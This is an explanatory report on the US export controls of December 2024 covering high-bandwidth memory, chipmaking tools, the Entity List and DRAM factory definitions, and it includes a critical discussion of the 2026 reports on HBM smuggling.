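# The December 2024 US export controls on high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and Chinese chip companies

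## The two rules of 2 December 2024 and the law they changed

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, issued two rules to slow China's production of advanced chips (together, the December 2024 package). In one, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, and claimed US authority over certain tools built outside the United States. In the other, it added 140 entities, most of them in China, to a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Both rules amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern US exports of civilian and dual-use items.

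### What an AI chip needs

The processors that train and run large AI models are among the hardest chips to manufacture. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. A factory builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. Over hundreds of steps, lithography machines print patterns, deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines cut material away, and other tools clean and inspect the result. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, largely on imported machines.

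US rules distinguish "advanced-node" chips from ordinary ones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) listed the limits as of December 2024. Logic chips, which do the computing, count as advanced if their transistors are non-planar (built upward from the surface instead of flat) or if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. NAND flash, used for storage, counts as advanced if it has 128 or more layers. BIS rewrote the separate test for DRAM, a computer's working memory, in the package.

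A fast processor also needs fast memory. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the longer of the two December rules, BIS explained that when logic gets faster and memory does not, the processor waits for data and much of its capability goes unused. Almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, connected vertically through the silicon, in the same package as the processor. In late 2024, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all HBM, and BIS stated that China's home-grown AI chips relied on imported HBM.

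### How a US export control works

An exporter follows four steps to find out whether it may ship an item. It determines whether US law covers the item, classifies it, and checks whether the destination, customer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, it applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy set in advance.

The first step is to determine whether an item or activity is "subject to the EAR", which BIS defines as being within its jurisdiction. Items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world are subject to the EAR. A foreign-made item can become subject to the EAR in either of two ways, and much of the December 2024 package depends on the difference between them.

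One route is the de minimis rule, under which an entire foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if controlled US parts exceed a set share of its value. Controlled parts are those that would themselves need a licence for the item's destination. Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software, gives the ordinary thresholds as 25% for most destinations and 10% for the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. If a machine built in Japan sells for $10 million and contains $2 million of controlled US parts, its share is 20%, so under this rule it would be subject to the EAR when shipped to Iran but not when shipped to China. BIS can also set the threshold at zero, so that any controlled US content is enough. A 2015 version of BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* already applied 0% to certain military and space items bound for arms-embargoed countries.

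The other route is a foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made rather than on the American share of its value. According to an October 2026 guide by the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, an item qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or major piece of equipment that is itself such a product. A Korean memory chip with no American parts can therefore be subject to the EAR because an American machine helped make it. On its own, this test would cover most of the world's chips, so BIS limits each rule to particular items, destinations, users or uses. TIMEWELL counted 11 such rules in the regulations on 1 October 2026.

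Each item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), or control number. In 3A090, the number for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods. B stands for production and test equipment, so chipmaking tools have numbers such as 3B001. D stands for software and E for technology. A final letter identifies a particular item, as in 3A090.c, the new entry for HBM. Each control number has reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, which determine the countries for which the exporter needs a licence.

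Country Group D:5 is the most important country list for the China controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as the list of US arms-embargoed countries and notes that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes. Macau is not in the group, but BIS usually names it alongside D:5. Many provisions also depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country can need a licence that other companies there do not.

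The identity of the customer can also trigger a requirement. The Entity List names organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS's shorter December rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), explains that a committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds an entity by majority vote but removes or changes an entry only by unanimous vote.

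The regulations also control how items are used. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a factory in China that makes advanced-node chips. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before it ships, and the package added eight.

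BIS may review a licence application case by case, with a presumption of approval, or with a presumption of denial. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows why it should be granted. BIS applied this policy to most of the entities it listed in December 2024. Exporters do not need to apply if their shipment qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The package created two such exceptions, one for some HBM shipments and one for less advanced equipment going to certain restricted factories.

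### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule created control numbers for advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain tools essential to making advanced-node chips. It also required licences for US persons who supported the development or production of certain chips in China. BIS reasoned that restricting finished chips would not be enough, because a country able to make its own could still get them. Because companies outside the United States made many of the chips, BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers. Neither applied generally to foreign-made chipmaking tools.

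A year later BIS tightened both parts of the controls. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of tool, moved the existing ones to 3B001 and 3B002, and required licences for all of them to Macau and Country Group D:5. A companion rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective on 17 November 2023, changed the performance limits for AI chips because BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It also extended the licence requirement for these chips from China to three country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, to hinder purchases through intermediaries. HBM shipped on its own still had no entry in 3A090, so a Chinese chip designer that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could still buy memory for processors of its own.

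The threshold for advanced DRAM also had a weakness. It was based on half-pitch, a measure of how finely a factory prints its circuits, and BIS found that memory makers could fit in far more data without crossing the threshold by using more compact cells or stacking chips. In public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules, exporters had also asked the government to name the factories and toolmakers it was worried about, so that each seller did not have to identify them alone.

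### The package of December 2024

BIS responded with an interim final rule and a final rule. An interim final rule is as binding as a final rule from its effective date, but the agency invites comments after issuing it and may revise it in response.

| | Interim final rule | Entity List rule |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register citation | 89 FR 96790 (5 December 2024) | 89 FR 96830 (5 December 2024) |
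| Main parts | Two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools; matching de minimis provisions, new red flags and a new DRAM test; HBM controls; clarification on software keys; new and revised control numbers | 140 additions; 14 changed entries; three removals from the Validated End-User programme, under which approved recipients can receive certain items without individual licences |
| Effective date | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
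| Delayed compliance date | 31 December 2024 for the HBM and tool controls, the foreign direct product rules and the DRAM test | 31 December 2024 for requirements linked to "Footnote 5", a mark on 16 of the entries |
| Comment deadline | 31 January 2025, later moved to 14 March 2025 | None |

Most of the new Entity List entries took effect at once, while sellers had four weeks to prepare for the controls on memory and tools. The package added 24 new types of controlled tool, according to *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides in which BIS staff later summarised it. For HBM, BIS set a limit on bandwidth per unit of area that every stack then in production exceeded. It placed the entry inside 3A090 so that stacks made outside the United States could come under US law without a new rule of their own. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced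 Computing* (2024) points out that a foreign direct product rule already covered that control number.

BIS said the rules were meant to impair China's capability to produce advanced-node chips, and its reasons were mainly military. It cited the Chinese leadership's aim of building a world-class military by 2049 and a national strategy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. It wrote that China's government had sought for decades an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry that would not rely on foreign suppliers, and that advanced chips would be used for autonomous weapons, weapons design, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. BIS cited legal authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security.

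To justify controlling foreign-made tools, BIS wrote that the earlier controls had been effective, but that Chinese "entities of concern" had kept buying tools produced outside the United States. Some of these tools were themselves products of US technology or software. Others needed components, such as chips, made with US technology, software or tools. BIS concluded that American technology was still essential to the tools the Chinese buyers were getting, and that a tool already restricted when it came from the United States should also be restricted when it came from elsewhere.

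BIS attached no quantities, company names or dates to the finding, so it does not show how large the gap was. The new controls also addressed only part of the problem BIS had identified. BIS generally exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, home to the largest toolmakers outside the United States. It said it did so because these countries' governments belong to multilateral control regimes and have the authority to control key tools themselves. BIS said it had calibrated the controls to hit advanced production without greatly disturbing commercial supply chains, and conceded that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

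### What is in force in December 2026

BIS amended the package in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025. It replaced the new DRAM limits with stricter ones because the December figures were based on a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some memory already in production. It also widened one of the two new foreign direct product rules. The December version applied to tools for entities that BIS had marked with Footnote 5. Since then, the rule has also applied to tools for unlisted factories in China that make advanced logic chips or DRAM.

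With those changes, the main controls on items still appear to be in force. Both new foreign direct product rules were in the regulations on 1 October 2026, according to TIMEWELL. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still carried the section on software keys in November 2025 and the list of exempted countries, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, in March 2026. On 19 November 2026 BIS brought into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster report that the new requirement excludes HBM by citing its entry, 3A090.c, and that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule that control of foreign-made HBM depends on. The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule,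 a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

BIS does not appear to have replaced the interim final rule of December 2024 with a final one, but exporters have to comply either way. BIS also issued temporary general licences, set to expire on 31 December 2026, that let certain companies send HBM and less sensitive toolmaking items to China for limited manufacturing work, mostly on products for use elsewhere. The Entity List additions were final and have no expiry date, so each remains until the committee votes unanimously to remove or change it.

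## High-bandwidth memory: what is controlled and what is not

Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* describes the construction of HBM2E, one of the middle generations. Four or eight layers of memory sit on a base die, a layer of logic that passes data between the memory and the processor. About 5,000 vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power through each layer. A packaging company solders the finished stack to an interposer, a piece of silicon that also carries the processor. Very fine wires in the interposer connect the stack to the processor. A typical processor has four to six stacks beside it.

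HBM is fast because it has many data lines. An HBM2E stack has 1,024 lines that each carry 3.2 gigabits per second, so it delivers about 410 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total (1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8). GDDR6, the ordinary memory of graphics cards, sits on a circuit board beside the processor. Each GDDR6 line is five times as fast, but a chip has only 32 of them and delivers 64 GB/s. Micron says a circuit board has room for about 384 data lines per processor, so designers who use graphics memory can gain bandwidth only by making each line faster, which takes a lot of power.

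### Why memory bandwidth limits AI

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a processor has to fetch from memory before it can compute with them. If a model has 40 billion weights of one byte each, the processor reads roughly 40 GB to produce each word for one user. According to Micron, a set of HBM2E stacks can supply one processor with at most 2,450 GB/s, enough to read the whole model about 61 times a second. Twelve GDDR6 chips supply 768 GB/s, enough for about 19 readings a second, and a faster processor would not raise either rate.

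Operators partly avoid this by serving many users each time the processor reads the weights, but each user's conversation adds data that the processor must also fetch. Training uses each weight more often per reading, although it also stores and retrieves large amounts of intermediate results.

Processors have improved much faster than memory for decades, a problem usually called the "memory wall". AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces the name to a 1994 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large data centre may hold 100,000 processors worth tens of thousands of dollars each, which would sit idle much of the time if their memory were slow. CSIS also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts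 for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

### The limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre

Control number 3A090.c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area or, if the stack is already in a package, the package's bandwidth divided by its area. BIS added that the entry includes any DRAM chip above the limit, whether or not it follows the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body. The related software and technology also need a licence.

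"Area" has to mean the footprint of the stack, with overlapping layers counted once. BIS does not say this explicitly, but no other reading fits its statement that all stacks then in production exceeded the limit. If an exporter added up the area of all eight memory layers in an HBM2E stack, the density would be less than 0.5.

A limit on bandwidth rather than bandwidth density would have been simpler but easier to avoid. If BIS had set it at 300 GB/s per stack, a manufacturer could have replaced one HBM2E stack of 410 GB/s with two half-sized stacks of 205 GB/s each. Both would pass, and together they would give the processor the same bandwidth in the same space. Their bandwidth density would match the original stack's, because halving both bandwidth and area leaves the ratio unchanged. BIS gave this as its reason for limiting density, noting that using more and smaller HBM chips would add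 little cost.

Manufacturers publish most of the figures needed to check memory against the limit. Micron gives a maximum size of 11 × 10 mm for HBM2E. Its 2023 product brief for HBM3E lists a bandwidth of more than 1.2 terabytes per second (1,200 GB/s) and a size of 11 × 11 mm. Standard HBM3 has the same footprint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's New HBM3 Gen2 is World's Fastest at 1.2 TB/s*. The area of HBM2 stacks is uncertain. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives no exact figure and assumes that the memory chips in them measure 100 to 125 mm².

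| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Above the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 to 307 | 100 to 125 (assumed) | 2.05 to 3.07 | Yes |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Yes |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Yes |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | Yes |
| GDDR6 graphics memory | 64 | 168 (12 × 14 mm package) | 0.4 | No |

The limit falls in a wide gap between GDDR6 and HBM. A GDDR6 chip would have to shrink to less than 32 mm², about a fifth of its package size, before 3A090.c covered it. Later generations of HBM are moving further above the limit. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* puts HBM4E at around 3,000 GB/s per stack, and a stack with that bandwidth would exceed 2 GB/s per mm² unless it covered 1,500 mm² or more.

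Because BIS measured density per device, a Chinese designer can still buy any number of graphics memory chips. Twelve of them deliver nearly twice the bandwidth of a single HBM2E stack, but they occupy about 2,000 mm² of circuit board, compared with 110 mm² for the stack. They are also constrained by the limit on data lines, so they are a poor substitute in a large AI processor.

### How Korean memory comes under US law

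SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM outside the United States, but stacks from their Korean factories came under US law when BIS added HBM to 3A090. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule of October 2022 covers them because, as CSIS points out, both companies use American chipmaking tools for all their chips. The de minimis rule does not cover a stack if it contains no American parts.

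South Korea has no exemption. It is not on the December package's list of 33 exempted countries, and that list covers only chipmaking tools, not memory. HBM made in Japan, which is on the list, is therefore treated the same as HBM made in South Korea.

HBM that comes under US law needs a licence only for certain destinations, buyers and uses. A Korean manufacturer can ship HBM to an American or Taiwanese customer without a licence if no other control on the buyer or its use applies. It needs one to ship HBM to China, to Macau or to another country in Group D:5. It also needs one if it knows the memory is for a company elsewhere that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those places. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS made this destination list shorter than the one for AI processors,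 which also included countries in Groups D:1 and D:4.

### Who can get a licence

For shipments to China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, BIS presumes approval if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and presumes denial otherwise. A Korean company that packages chips at its own plant in China can therefore expect a licence. BIS also excluded HBM sold on its own from the two licence exceptions it had created for less powerful AI chips, because a buyer could divert the memory into processors for training advanced models.

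Sellers of the oldest HBM can also use the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which permits shipments without an individual licence for stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². By the figures above, HBM2 narrowly qualifies and HBM2E does not. At 307 GB/s, an HBM2 stack smaller than about 93 mm² would exceed the limit.

The country-wide control begins at 2, and a stack between 2 and 3.3 needs a licence unless the seller meets every condition of the exception. The 3.3 figure caused some confusion when the rule came out. CSIS treated it as the start of the country-wide control, and The Next Platform described it as the limit for HBM exports to China. CSIS was right about the purpose, however, because government officials told it that they meant HBM2 to remain available to China under strict checks.

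Most of the conditions are there to keep the memory from going astray on its way into a finished product:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a Group A:5 country, a set of close US partners that includes South Korea, and must have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- For shipments to China, Macau or another D:5 country, the company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
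- The seller must ship the memory straight to the site that will package it with the processor. The only intermediaries allowed are freight forwarders and customs agents whom the packaging site has hired.
- The site must not be at a factory in China, Macau or another D:5 country that produces advanced-node chips.
- The finished product must not itself exceed the limits for AI chips, except where a temporary general licence allows the packaging work.

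A packaging site with American or allied headquarters then confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other site has to send the finished chips back to the seller, who must count the HBM units inside and compare the total with the number shipped before forwarding the chips to the customer.

A gap of more than 1% in this count is a red flag. If a seller ships 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 9,880, the gap is 1.2%. The seller must hold the finished chips and stop further HBM shipments to that designer and that packaging site until it can explain the gap. If it cannot, it must report the dates, quantities, names, end use and what it has done about the problem to BIS within 60 days of discovering the gap. BIS expected about ten of these reports a year.

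BIS presented the exception as a convenience for American and allied companies that own and run their packaging sites, even in China. The legal text also covers sites with other owners, for which it provides the return-and-count procedure. The count is a good check on theft during packaging, but it cannot show what happens to the memory after the customer receives the finished chip.

### Memory attached to a processor

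Most HBM ends up in the same package as a processor. 3A090.c does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if the package's "dominant function" is processing. The exporter instead classifies the whole package by its processor, under 3A090.a, 3A090.b or another control number.

Those two entries depend on Total Processing Performance, which is the speed of a chip's calculations multiplied by the number of bits in each, and on performance density, which is that figure divided by the processor's area. Neither measure includes memory. Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. Entry 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips.

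Two packages might each contain one HBM3E stack. The first has a data-centre processor rated at 5,000, so it needs a licence for export to China as an AI chip. The second has a processor rated at 100, far below the thresholds in both AI chip entries. If processing is its dominant function, the HBM control does not cover it either, even though the stack on its own would have a density about five times the limit.

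BIS knowingly gave up control of packaged memory. It explained that its concern was HBM exported on its own, which Chinese companies could build into their own AI chips. Once a manufacturer had incorporated the memory into another product, BIS considered the controls on that product sufficient. This also follows the regulations' usual practice of classifying a part with the machine that contains it.

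BIS blocked the simplest way around the definition by keeping HBM in 3A090.c even when it is permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface and contains the circuitry for sending and receiving signals. Every HBM stack has a base die of roughly this kind, so a seller might otherwise have argued that any stack was already packaged with logic.

The rule gives no test for "dominant function", and the obvious tests give different results. Under a test of value, a package with expensive memory and a nearly worthless processor would clearly fail. But if HBM makes up half the manufacturing cost of an ordinary Nvidia chip, the same test would put genuine AI processors close to the line. A test of use would depend on whether anyone would buy the package for the work its processor can do. This test separates the two cases better, but the exporter would need to know something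 about the market and the customer.

### The reports of November 2026

In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a way of exploiting this weakness that had begun to catch on among smugglers. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) outlines the method. One smuggler runs a chip design company whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies outside China combine these processors with Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and the packages are exported as processors. Workshops in China then recover the memory, losing much of it in the process, and discard the rest of the package.

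A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now sold in China for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next leading AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

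According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, SemiAnalysis had already reported a similar trade in HBM2E in April 2025, in which the Taiwanese design company Faraday Technology had memory packaged with a cheap processor and sent to China. Faraday denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei, and its president said that nobody could recover an HBM unit in this way. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed the flow had stopped. AI Frontiers repeated that judgement in February 2026, saying it was based on the companies' revenues returning to normal, but warned that the incentive to smuggle remained. A fall in the known participants' revenue does not rule out new participants.

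How much memory reaches China by this route is unknown. The Information itself called the extent unclear, and TechRadar noted that the account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and includes no volumes, seizures or failure rates. The price is weak evidence of the volume. A rise to $4,000 suggests that buyers in China are short of HBM, which was the purpose of the control, but memory was becoming scarce and expensive everywhere. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM costs rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

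There is also some technical reason for doubt. Micron states that manufacturers cannot remove and replace a faulty part on a silicon interposer, and have to scrap the whole package. However, Micron was describing repair, which has to leave a working product. A smuggler needs only the memory to survive and can afford to lose many stacks at $4,000 each. AI Frontiers adds that the companies in the earlier trade had reportedly attached the memory loosely to make it easy to remove.

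Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* raises the possibility that the trade is technically legal, since the processor determines the package's classification. TechRadar doubts this, because processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. The text of the rule favours TechRadar's view, because the exclusion depends on what the package mainly does, and that can't be processing if nobody intends to use the processor.

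Even if the first shipment were lawful, the later sale would be hard to defend. BIS requires a licence to transfer HBM within China as well as to ship it there, and a stack removed from its package is stand-alone HBM again. The rule has little effect on a workshop in Shenzhen, which US officials cannot inspect, but it matters more to memory makers and packaging companies in allied countries, which face penalties if they knew, or had reason to know, where the memory was going.

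### BIS's response, and the choice it faces

BIS has not publicly changed the exclusion. It issued a rule on 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the reports, but did not mention packaged HBM in its summary of the changes. One of those changes could still affect the trade. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process are controlled AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes transistor counts of around 30 to 40 billion as the new dividing line. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule gives designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A packaging company may therefore have to turn away some suspicious customers. But BIS aimed the presumption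 at powerful processors that their designers pass off as weak, and the processors in the reported trade really are weak.

There are good reasons for some kind of exclusion. Manufacturers have used HBM in ordinary products since 2015, when it first appeared in an AMD graphics processor sold mainly for video games. Without the exclusion, exporting any package with a modern HBM stack to China would require a licence, whatever its processor could do, and BIS's performance limits for AI chips would lose much of their purpose. BIS's reasoning also holds for honest sales. A Chinese company that buys a finished processor with its memory attached gets a product of known and limited power, and gains no HBM for its own designs unless it removes the memory.

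The case for closing the gap begins with that last condition. BIS gave up control of packaged memory on the assumption that controls on the package would be enough, but reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some buyers want the package only for the memory inside. The gap also weakens the controls most where BIS wanted them to be strictest. License Exception HBM excludes HBM3E and requires sellers to account for each unit of the much older HBM2, yet HBM3E packaged with a weak processor can avoid both restrictions.

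BIS could set a numerical test, for example by requiring a licence when a package has far more memory bandwidth than its processor can use. This would be easier to apply than the "dominant function" test, but it would catch some legitimate chips that need fast memory for modest amounts of computing. Smugglers could also evade it by using slightly better processors.

AI Frontiers proposed a narrower remedy nine months before the latest reports. It wanted BIS to issue red-flag guidance telling chipmakers, packaging companies and other suppliers to watch for orders that would leave advanced HBM easy to remove. It also wanted BIS to investigate whether companies in Taiwan or South Korea had knowingly supplied such products, and called for rewards for whistleblowers. This approach would keep the exclusion for ordinary products and rely more on the words "dominant function", which BIS can enforce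 without rewriting the definition. It would also require staff to enforce it, and CSIS counted only a few hundred BIS employees overseeing trillions of dollars of exports. AI Frontiers urged Congress to grant the agency's request for $303 million, a 60% increase in its budget.

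## When a memory factory counts as advanced

A Chinese company that cannot import HBM can try to make it, beginning with the DRAM layers. US law limits what a memory factory in China can buy, and the limits depend largely on whether the factory makes advanced-node chips. The distinction matters especially for CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, because BIS left it off the Entity List in December 2024.

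### What an advanced factory needs a licence to buy

The main rule is section 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It requires a licence for any goods subject to the EAR if the seller knows that they are for developing or producing chips at an advanced-node factory in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes goods not listed individually on the control list, such as ordinary screws and tubing. If one building contains an advanced production line and an ordinary one, supplies for either line need a licence.

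A seller who is unsure whether the factory counts as advanced needs a licence only for production equipment, materials, software and technology that fall in the electronics category of the control list.

| What the seller knows about the factory | Listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology | Other items subject to the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
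| It makes chips, but the seller does not know whether they are advanced | Licence | No licence under this rule |
| It makes only ordinary chips | No licence under this rule | No licence under this rule |

No licence exception overrides the factory rule. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned factories, but presumes approval if the factory's owner is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and no Chinese company holds a majority stake. A Korean memory maker can therefore expect licences for its plant in China. If a foreign product that needs no licence would do the same job, BIS decides case by case.

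An ordinary factory, in the bottom row of the table, can still buy a good deal. In replies to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) confirmed that sellers can ship less sensitive tools, under control numbers 3B991 and 3B992, to such a factory without a licence if they know that the factory makes no advanced-node chips. The most sensitive tools need a licence for every factory in China, whatever it makes.

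The same definition also applies outside section 744.23. US persons need a licence to ship or service items for an advanced factory whose owner is headquartered in China or Macau, even if the items are outside US jurisdiction. Since January 2025, the definition has determined which unlisted DRAM factories come under one of the foreign direct product rules for tools. A small change in a technical limit can therefore cut a factory off from many suppliers at once.

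### The old test: 18 nanometres

In October 2022 BIS classed DRAM as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometres (nm) or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next.

DRAM stores each bit in a cell made of a transistor and a capacitor. Wires called wordlines cross other wires called bitlines, and the chip uses one of each to reach a cell. In the standard layout, a cell takes up the area of six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. With a half-pitch of 18 nm, that area is 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres (µm²).

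BIS dropped the 18 nm test because it missed compact cells and stacked chips. If a factory stayed at 19 nm but reduced the cell's area from six squares to four, each 19 nm on a side, the cell would occupy about 0.0014 µm². That is a quarter smaller than a standard 18 nm cell, but the factory still would not have counted as advanced under the old test.

Stacking has a larger effect on density. An HBM2E stack with eight 16-gigabit layers and a 110 mm² footprint holds about 1.16 gigabits per square millimetre. Stacking does not change the half-pitch of each layer, so the old test did not capture HBM as such.

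Half-pitch was also ambiguous, because a DRAM chip contains several repeating patterns with different spacings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not said in 2022 how to measure it. After an exporter complained, BIS agreed in October 2023 that the definition needed a method of calculation and added one.

### The limits of December 2024

The December package replaced half-pitch with two measures of the finished memory. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if it met either of them:

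- a cell area of less than 0.0019 µm², or
- a memory density of more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

BIS defined cell area as wordline times bitline, which in practice means multiplying the spacing of the two sets of wires. Memory density is capacity divided by footprint. Together, these measures account for the workarounds that had troubled BIS, because making a cell more compact reduces its area even if the half-pitch stays the same, and stacking more layers raises density even if the cells don't shrink.

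BIS wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially the production of HBM for advanced computing chips. It wrote that it did not intend to change how the controls currently affected factories.

The limit was in gigabits, but an explanatory note mistakenly told readers to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. The eight-layer stack described above holds 128 gigabits, or 16 gigabytes. A seller who followed the note would have divided 16 by 110, obtained 0.145, and concluded that the stack was well within the limit, when its density was actually four times the limit.

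### The correction of January 2025

BIS changed both limits and added a third test in its rule of 16 January 2025 (90 FR 5298), six weeks after the December rule appeared in the Federal Register.

| | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell area | Less than 0.0019 µm² | Less than 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | More than 0.288 gigabits per mm² | More than 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Through-silicon vias | No test | More than 3,000 per die |
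| Unit of capacity in the note | Gigabytes | Gigabits |

Meeting any one of the three tests is enough for a memory factory to count as advanced. Both revised limits are stricter because they also cover chips with larger cells and lower densities.

The December figures came from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast. It gives 18 nm DRAM a cell area of 0.00194 µm², which matches the six-square calculation, and a density of 0.288. But BIS found from production data that chips the industry treated as 18 nm had larger cells and stored less per square millimetre. These chips fell outside the December limits, so BIS had unintentionally made the control looser than the old one.

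BIS called the revision a clarification of what it had intended to cover, but acknowledged in the same passage that sellers now faced controls at DRAM factories that the December definition had missed.

The third test concerns through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM. BIS said only that it added the test to make sure the definition covered all the DRAM it was meant to cover. Its practical advantage is that it applies to each die. Each layer of Micron's HBM2E has about 5,000 vias, so a factory making these layers counts as advanced before they are stacked, even if it uses large, old-fashioned memory cells.

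### A CXMT chip under the three definitions

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to measure them, examined CXMT's first DDR5 memory, the current standard for PCs and servers. It found the chips in a memory kit sold under the Gloway brand. According to the findings posted on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, each chip stores 16 gigabits, has an area of 66.99 mm² and is made with CXMT's fourth-generation process, G4. TechInsights put G4's feature size at 16.0 nm.

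The wordlines are 41.7 nm apart and the bitlines 47.9 nm. Multiplying the two gives a cell area of 1,997 square nanometres, or 0.0020 µm². Dividing 16 gigabits by 66.99 mm² gives a density of 0.239. The three versions of the definition treat the chip as follows:

1. **October 2022.** If TechInsights' feature size is taken as the half-pitch, 16 nm is below 18 nm and the chip is advanced.
2. **December 2024.** The cell area of 0.0020 µm² is not below 0.0019, and the density of 0.239 is not above 0.288. The chip is ordinary.
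3. **January 2025.** The cell area is below 0.0026 µm² and the density is above 0.20. The chip is advanced on both counts.

The first result is less certain than the other two because it depends on which features are measured. Half the wordline spacing is 20.9 nm, which would put the chip outside the 2022 limit, but half the spacing of the active areas, where the transistors sit, is 14.9 nm. TechInsights' figure of 16.0 nm matches one-third of the bitline spacing, which would equal the half-pitch in the ideal six-square layout. TechInsights presented the chip as finer than the 18 nm that US rules allowed.

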